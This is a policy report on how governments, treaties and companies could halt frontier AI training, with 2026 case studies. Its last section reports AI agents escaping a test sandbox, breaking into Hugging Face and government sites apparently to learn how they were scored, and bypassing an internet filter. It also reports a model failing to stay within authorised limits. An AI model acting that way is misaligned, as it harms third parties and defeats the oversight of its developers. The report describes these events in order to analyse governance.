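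Two emergency laws give the American president only a weak basis for ordering a halt. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign country or national. He might use it to stop OpenAI from selling to customers abroad or taking money from Abu Dhabi, but it would not obviously apply to an American company training a model at home with American money. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or seize certain devices that emit radio waves. A creative lawyer could argue that this includes the servers in a data centre, though no president has tried. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, dismisses both acts as a basis for compulsory government review of models, because courts would probably reject such broad readings.

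The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has a narrower power that it has already used. Its settlements have required companies to delete models they built with illegally collected data. But it has to bring these cases one at a time, usually after the company has trained the model.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group of customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality,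 so within hours it turned off both models for everyone.

A tester, reportedly Anthropic's investor and supplier Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the resulting dispute in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser, gave the government's side. He said the flaw could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

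The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, which requires a licence to send certain technology abroad. Showing such technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), officials had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

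Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's parameters or code, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The regulation cited in the letter was also an odd choice, because it concerns military-intelligence users from a few countries such as Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

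The department's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If rivals can copy a model's abilities that way, access gives away some of the technology. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still do not treat giving a foreigner that program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

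A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access a week later, announcing that the government had relaxed the controls.

The order still allowed Anthropic to train models. The company's American staff could have started training a larger one that same evening, and it kept selling its other models. But a longer ban might have slowed research, because Anthropic and its competitors employ many foreign scientists, and those without permanent residence would have lost access to the models they were working on.

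The order also showed how quickly a company will obey the US government while the law is unclear. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every developer asked to submit models for "voluntary" vetting. A president could back a request for a training pause with the same threat. Companies might agree for a few weeks, but they would have more reason to sue as the pause cost them more.

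### Bills before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give the government clearer powers. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of some AI systems after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and a company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model still in training has earned nothing, so the bill would not allow the government to stop its training run.

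A company that defied an emergency order under the bill would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $120 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be about a sixth of its revenue. The threat of criminal prosecution or a court order would probably deter it more.

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September to ban superintelligence goes much further. The House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and forbid companies to train, modify or fine-tune one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The president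 could shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly or extend it by leaving posts empty.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a binding pause on training would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

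If Congress ordered a halt, a First Amendment challenge would be serious but far from certain to succeed. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because source code can be a form of speech. The Institute for Law & AI thinks model parameters are easier to restrict than source code, because they are instructions for a computer that no human can read. A limit on computing power might be even easier to defend, since it regulates the use of machines regardless of what anyone wants to publish.

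### China

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and regulators can suspend one that breaks the rules. The rules don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so as written they give the government no more power over training than American law does.

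In practice the Communist Party and the government can stop a Chinese company without much concern for the exact law. In November 2020, officials halted the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 they banned cryptocurrency mining, which, like AI training, uses warehouses full of specialised computers. China's visible share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from about 44 per cent in May to almost nothing in July. Some miners moved abroad and others hid, and by early 2022 researchers at Cambridge estimated that China again had about a fifth of the total. A frontier training run would be harder to hide than a small bitcoin mine because it usually needs thousands of chips working closely together.

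Beijing can also limit what its companies send abroad, and it has put some algorithms on its export-control list. But once DeepSeek or Alibaba has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep running and modifying it, whatever Beijing later orders.

### The European Union's market

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over any general-purpose AI model that a company puts on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category.

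The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and ask the developer to reduce a risk. If this is not enough, it can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

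None of this lets the Commission stop a training run, whether in Texas or in France. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that plans to sell in Europe has to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends, but it doesn't have to wait for permission to continue. The developer could also keep the model out of Europe and use it elsewhere. The Commission's influence over American training therefore depends on how much American companies want European customers.

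European privacy regulators have more direct power over training, but only over the data. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator took X to court, and the company agreed to stop using certain public posts by European users to train its Grok models, though it could still train on everything else. Privacy regulators can also close a service. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. The Italian regulator issued a similar order against DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model's parameters remained free to download.

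### Britain and the UAE

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release with the companies' permission, and it cannot order them to delay a release. Ministers can block some takeovers of AI companies on national-security grounds, but this power does not stop a company's existing owner from training models.

In an emergency, British ministers could do much more. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations that ban specified activities and take control of property, if the regulations are urgently needed to deal with a threat of serious harm. The regulations last up to 30 days unless ministers renew them, and Parliament must approve them within a week. No government has used these powers, even during the pandemic. Parliament could also pass a permanent ban, and British courts could not strike it down as unconstitutional. Google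 DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so either measure would stop some important researchers, but Google could continue the work in California.

The UAE's rulers can legislate by decree, but they may not need to. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, and could probably stop a G42 project by telling the company to end it.

### Stopping construction

Governments have been more successful at delaying data centres than models. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause delays sites still waiting for a connection but lets those already connected keep running. Developers can also get around it by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

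Texas also has authority over some working data centres, but its purpose is to protect the electricity grid. A 2025 state law requires the largest new electricity users to be able to cut their consumption when the grid is about to fail. The grid operator could use this law to interrupt a training run for a few hours to keep homes supplied, but not because the model looked dangerous.

Local opposition may slow more construction. In November 2026, American voters approved dozens of ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But companies can often build elsewhere. After Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, many developers went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. A construction pause would limit frontier AI only if it covered most of the places with enough cheap power,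 and even then companies could keep training with the chips they already had.

### When a foreign state owns part of the project

One complication when the money comes from a foreign government is sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally do not judge another state. Most major economies make an exception for commercial activity. To decide whether an activity is commercial, US courts look at what the state did, regardless of why it did it. In a 1992 case about Argentine bonds, the Supreme Court held that a government issuing bonds was acting commercially, even though it was trying to manage a national financial crisis. China long gave foreign states almost complete immunity, but adopted a commercial exception in a law that took effect in 2024.

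By this test, buying shares in OpenAI or building a data centre for rent is commercial, even if a government's real aim is national power. MGX might not qualify for immunity in the United States anyway. A company usually counts as part of a foreign state there only if the state directly owns most of its shares, and state-linked companies founded MGX. An order to stop training would go to OpenAI, which gains no immunity from having MGX as a shareholder.

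Sovereign immunity would protect a foreign government if an American court tried to stop it from doing something only governments do. If Abu Dhabi granted a licence for a huge training run by its own security services, a judge in California could not cancel it. To stop the run, other governments would have to use diplomacy, sanctions or control of the chip supply.

The second complication is that a government may have to compensate foreign investors for a halt. Thousands of investment treaties promise these investors fair treatment, and payment if a government expropriates their property. Many let an investor take a government to international arbitration without going through that government's courts. A foreign data-centre owner could claim indirect expropriation, arguing that a long pause had made its building almost worthless.

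Governments can answer investors' claims for compensation with the regulatory-powers defence. In 2005 a tribunal rejected a claim by Methanex, a Canadian company that made an ingredient of a petrol additive that California had banned. The tribunal reasoned that a government doesn't owe compensation for a non-discriminatory rule that it adopts for a public purpose and with due process, unless it had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. In 2016 another tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over rules on cigarette packets.

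A pause on every training run above a compute limit would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge under this reasoning. A pause that targeted a single foreign-owned company or broke a written promise of electricity or permits would be harder to defend. Germany's experience suggests that governments may pay anyway. In 2021 the country agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion to settle disputes over its accelerated exit from nuclear power. One of them, Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall, had brought a treaty claim.

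Arbitrators usually award money and leave the law in place, so an investor's claim under an investment treaty would make a pause more expensive without ending it. The United States and the UAE have no such treaty, so the Emirati investor MGX would normally have to rely on American law if Washington halted OpenAI. France does have a treaty with the UAE, and MGX might be able to use it if France stopped the data-centre campus that MGX is helping to build there. Governments that agreed on a pause could also agree to bar their investors from bringing such claims against one another.

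### Stargate UAE, step by step

Suppose OpenAI is training a frontier model in the first part of Stargate UAE, G42's campus in Abu Dhabi, and someone wants the training to stop.

The US Commerce Department could stop granting the licences Nvidia needs to export its most advanced chips to the UAE. That would stop the campus from growing, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running. The department could also forbid OpenAI to send a model's parameters to the campus. That order would have a much firmer legal basis than the one to Anthropic, since Rozenshtein considers the parameters the "cleanest fit" for export controls. OpenAI would have to obey, because it is an American company with most of its staff and property in the United States.

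That should stop OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi, but G42 would still have a building full of chips. It could use them to run or train other models, including open-weight ones from China, unless its licences prevented it. US inspectors would have no legal authority to enter the site against Abu Dhabi's wishes. Washington's best threat would be to refuse G42 more chips.

Abu Dhabi could stop every machine on the campus by telling G42 to shut the campus down or by cutting its power. OpenAI would lose any part of the training run that it had not saved elsewhere. If OpenAI had a recent copy in the United States, it could continue there as soon as it found enough free chips. It might sue G42 for breach of contract, but getting the power restored through a court would take longer than the shutdown had.

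OpenAI's board could stop the company's training in Abu Dhabi, Texas and everywhere else at once, which neither government could easily do. The board would not need a new law or a licence. But it could not order G42 to leave the chips idle, and OpenAI might still have to pay for them. If G42 found another customer that Washington accepted, the same chips could be training a competitor's model a few weeks later.

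Investors would have the least power. SoftBank, a partner in the campus, could try to withhold money for later buildings, but neither it nor MGX could stop the current run without having negotiated an unusual veto. Sheikh Tahnoon could stop the run, but his authority to do so would come from his role as chairman of G42 or as a senior state official, not from MGX's shares in OpenAI.

If every government except those of the United States and China agreed to a halt, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could continue training in the United States until Washington found a legal way to stop them. DeepSeek and Alibaba could continue until Beijing told them to stop.

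## How are international limits enforced when no authority stands above states?

Apart from UN Security Council orders, international limits depend mostly on states policing one another. States have done this with mixed results for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and more successfully for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### What the Security Council could order

Under Article 39, in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council decides whether a situation threatens international peace. If it finds a threat, it can order member states to cut off trade or take other measures short of force, and it can authorise force if those measures fail. The Charter generally keeps the UN out of countries' domestic affairs, but members accepted an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, so a government could not escape an order by pointing out that a data centre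 was on its own soil.

The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Security Council has applied the phrase to much more than war, including, in 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Council could therefore legally declare that training AI systems above some limit threatens the peace, and order every state to forbid it.

That order would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). The Charter requires a member to abstain from some votes on disputes it is party to, but not from votes on Chapter VII measures. The United States could therefore veto an order that would stop OpenAI, and China could veto one that would stop DeepSeek. Even if both voted for a pause, each could later veto any penalty for its own cheating.

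The closest precedent for a worldwide order of this kind is Resolution 1540. In early 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. His customers included Libya, Iran and North Korea, and he supplied them through companies and middlemen in several countries. Existing treaties mainly restricted governments and did little about private traders. In April the UN Security Council voted unanimously to require every state to outlaw the manufacture, purchase and transport of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and to guard related materials and control their export. The duty applied at once to all UN members, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

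The permanent members gave up little by adopting Resolution 1540, since none of them wanted smugglers to have nuclear weapons, but a pause would require at least two of them to give up a great deal. Enforcement of the resolution is also weak, because the committee that collects governments' reports on their own laws cannot inspect or punish anyone. The resolution's definition of a non-state actor leaves out anyone acting under a state's lawful authority, so an AI resolution with the same wording would exempt any company whose government had licensed its work.

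Nighat Dad, who served on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the power to slow AI development lies with a handful of companies and the few governments that host them. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, said that a larger role for the UN would depend on convincing the US government, and he called that "an extremely uphill task".

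### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, and they pass laws that bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to ban chemical weapons for everyone on its territory and for its citizens abroad. The United States passed such a law in 1998.

National courts can narrow the laws that put a treaty into effect. Federal prosecutors used the 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car and door handle of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover a local assault. AI companies have good lawyers who could challenge any unclear wording, so a law to carry out a pause would have to state exactly which training runs it forbids.

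If a company breaks the limit anyway, other governments will want to know whether they can hold its home state responsible. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (Bekker, 2023), a paper on state-owned enterprises (SOEs), explains that the framework for deciding this is a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, including provincial governments and officials who disobey orders. If a US national laboratory secretly trained a model above the limit, the US government could not avoid responsibility by blaming the laboratory's director.

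A state is legally responsible for a private company's conduct only in limited cases. One is when the company exercises governmental powers. If a railway has its own police, for example, the state is responsible for the policing but not for ticket sales. Another is when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the control must extend to the conduct in question. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but declined to treat everything the rebels did as American conduct.

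Owning a company also doesn't by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. An arbitration tribunal refused to hold Iran responsible when its state oil company took over property, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals did hold the state responsible when they had evidence of such direction. By this reasoning, MGX's purchase of OpenAI shares is not an act of the UAE. An instruction from Sheikh Tahnoon to train a forbidden model at G42 could be one if he gave it as national security adviser, but he also chairs G42, so it would be hard to prove which role he gave it in.

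Treaty drafters can make each state responsible for what it fails to prevent. When militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice did not regard them as agents of Iran in the initial stage of the occupation, but it still found that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. A pause treaty could similarly oblige each member to prevent anyone on its territory from training above the limit, whoever owned the chips. A state that failed would have to stop the breach and repair the harm. Other members could respond with countermeasures, which are peaceful steps that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade obligation.

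### Five agreements and how states enforce them

| Agreement | Who could break it | Role of private industry | Inspection | Penalty | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A few dozen states with the necessary technology | Builds reactors and supplies fuel under licence | International inspectors check declared nuclear material | Loss of nuclear trade; referral to the Security Council | Iraq, Libya, North Korea |
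| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any state with a chemical industry | Makes many possible ingredients for ordinary uses | International inspectors visit military and private sites | Loss of voting rights; limits on trade; referral to the Council | Syria; Western governments also accuse Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any state with advanced biology | Uses similar equipment for vaccines and medicines | None | Complaint to the Council | Soviet Union |
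| Montreal Protocol | At first, a few dozen chemical producers | Makes almost all the restricted chemicals | National reports, backed by scientists' air samples | Trade bans; loss of aid | Russia in the 1990s; illegal factories in China in the 2010s |
| US-Soviet arms limits | Two states | Builds American weapons under government contract | Satellites, and on-site visits from 1988 | The other side builds more weapons or leaves | Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk; a banned Russian missile |

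The arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union depended on reciprocity. If one side cheated, the other could go back to building weapons. Each side had to notice the other's cheating and be willing to act on it, but neither needed a court or the Security Council.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is often unwilling to enforce agreements. It thinks officials come to value the negotiations for their own sake and keep observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped. Some evidence supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but didn't leave the treaty until 2019. But patience sometimes works. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk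 in breach of their treaty on missile defences. It stayed in the treaty and kept complaining, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach and his government agreed to dismantle the radar.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade to get countries to join. Its members phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and stopped trading them with countries that stayed outside. As more countries joined, the others had fewer countries to trade CFCs with. A fund paid for poorer members to switch to other chemicals. It also helped that DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes.

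In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. The scientists could detect the breach without entering a factory because CFCs escape into the air and stay there for decades, whereas a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

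The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that private companies can accept foreign inspectors. Chemical plants declare what they make, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have carried out thousands of industrial inspections since 1997. To protect trade secrets, a company can negotiate which documents and equipment the inspectors see. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has done so. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national-security grounds.

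The Chemical Weapons Convention's penalties are weaker than its inspections. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia repeatedly used its Security Council veto to protect the Syrian government.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the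 institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the breach in 1992. The civilian cover and the lack of inspections had helped hide a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, far more than a frontier AI developer needs.

North Korea's case went differently because inspectors found the problem early. The country joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but the deal collapsed in late 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal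 again and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed no Chapter VII sanctions until October 2006, five days after the country tested a nuclear weapon. Those sanctions and later ones made the programme more expensive but did not end it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The programme was detected 14 years before the first test, but the other states still could not agree on a penalty severe enough to stop it.

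### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals often refuse inspections that could expose cheating, even when both would benefit from a limit, because inspections can endanger the country being inspected. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement may also learn how to attack that country or beat it in an arms race.

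In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it. Ignoring for now the danger of being watched, the first state will keep a deal only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt to arm in a given period, and $\lambda$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. $S$ is the total value a deal saves the two states compared with punishment, and also the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. $G$ is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if caught and punished, $k$ is the cost of trying, and $\delta$ is a number just below 1 that makes future gains worth slightly less than present ones. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

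Suppose that $S$ is 20, $G$ is 60 and $k$ is 1, and that $\delta$ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, deterring it requires monitoring that catches at least 17 per cent of attempts. If the chance is 30 per cent, monitoring has to catch at least 79 per cent. So if states can break out faster, inspection may have to be much more intrusive.

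Inspection also must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or race than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal with inspections is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough inspection to deter cheating. In their model, the two sides would always reach a deal if inspection carried no security risk, however tempting it was to cheat.

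Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived. The United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. By 2003 Iraq had no such weapons, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding them, and the United States invaded that year.

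The trade-off can also determine which weapons a treaty covers. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit military aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why the superpowers agreed to limit missiles in 1972 after similar talks had failed in 1964.

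The superpowers made the INF Treaty possible by changing how inspections worked. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed inspecting a single production site, where a sensor would detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their military had opposed inspections largely to hide its own waste and incompetence. So a government's security objection to inspections may be exaggerated, and new leaders may be better placed to recognise this. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's later book, says that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

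*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* explains the lack of inspections better than the lack of penalties. In the model, a state that detects cheating ends the deal and punishes the cheater. But North Korea's neighbours knew about its plutonium for years and disagreed about how much risk to take to stop it.

### How treaties end

States often leave an agreement legally instead of breaking it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit terms of treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. Most of the treaties focus on how a dissatisfied member can leave, and none defines the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and can end.

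Several weapons treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and the member decides whether they do. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying the treaty prevented it from protecting its people against terrorists and hostile states. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

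A long list of members is poor evidence that a treaty works unless somebody can check what they are doing. No country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol or the Biological Weapons Convention. Most members of the Montreal Protocol have complied and would lose by leaving. But the Soviet Union could violate the Biological Weapons Convention without withdrawing, because nobody could inspect it.

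Finke recommends that an AI agreement limit training compute for five years, while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months. Members would therefore have time to respond if an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to compete. Only about a quarter of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

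Four months' notice may be too short if the departing member is the United States or China. Either would already have the data centres and could start training when the notice expired, or secretly before then. Removing the exit clause would not solve this. International law sometimes lets a state end a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. A government that believed it was about to fall permanently behind might leave even if it had no legal right to.

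### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI most resembles the US-Soviet case in how few states matter. If the United States and China agreed, each could threaten to resume training if the other did, without permission from the Security Council. The largest data centres are also somewhat like battleships, since they are expensive, take months or years to build and are difficult to hide. Governments that control the supply of advanced chips could copy the Montreal Protocol by refusing to sell them to countries outside the agreement. Experience with chemical plants suggests private owners would accept inspectors if they could protect their secrets and knew their competitors faced the same rules.

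However, a finished data centre is closer to a 1930s aircraft factory than to a battleship. The same chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next, and the building looks much the same from outside. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit dangerous military uses of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic solution to the interwar problem, which was to ban all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell civilian ones from military ones. The equivalent for AI would be to close the largest data centres, which would be much easier to verify, but customers would lose services they already use.

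Inspecting a data center might also be riskier than inspecting a chemical plant, because a frontier model's parameters fit on a few portable drives and a spy on the inspection team could steal them. The sensor used under the INF Treaty is a better precedent than free access for inspectors, if engineers can design a device that measures how much computing a site is doing without revealing what is on the chips.

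Referral to the Security Council would work only against countries that no permanent member wanted to protect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Montreal Protocol also required less of the leading powers than a pause would. The NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons while banning everyone else from acquiring them, and the Montreal Protocol replaced CFCs with other chemicals that the same companies could sell. A pause would require the leading AI developers to stop first, and they have no substitute product of similar value.

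AI rivals might also have little time to respond to cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls this the response window, the time between a country discovering a rival's secret advance and losing its own position. In an illustrative model, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at the start of a pause. If it resumed two years later, it would need less than six months, because both countries would have kept adding chips without improving their models. These numbers depend on assumptions about how fast computing power grows and how quickly ideas spread. But even 12 months is short compared with the five years the United States took to leave the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it.

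## Could the companies pause together on their own?

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to halt some of their own work in 2026, but no group of frontier developers had announced a joint pause by the end of November. In a joint pause, competitors would agree to stop at the same time, and each would want some assurance that the others had stopped.

### The pauses of 2026

Several of the pauses followed an accident in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the test's closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according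 to the news site Common Dreams.

OpenAI's agents also got into US Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites and the portal of Australia's public health system, as Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during the company's own tests.

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both pauses involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

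| Announced in 2026 | Company | Preceding incident | What stopped | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks for most of it; 28 August for the largest run |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations | External cyberattack tests; riskier reinforcement-learning exercises | Several weeks |
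| Late September | OpenAI | Further misbehaviour by agents | Training, testing and running its most capable models with software tools | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| 30 November | Anthropic | None, according to Amodei | The first stage of training its next model; general release of new frontier models | January at the earliest for training; better detection of misuse for releases |

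News agencies gave different reasons for the September pause. Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got around an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to the earlier visits to government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

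Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. A pause can begin quickly this way, but the decision is left to managers who also have a product to release. According to a New York Times report cited by Görgen, OpenAI employees warned months before the Hugging Face attack that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Managers reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to meet the release schedule.

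None of these pauses bound a competitor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI announced its broadest pause. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic used its November delay to strengthen security and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to this work, planned to move more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

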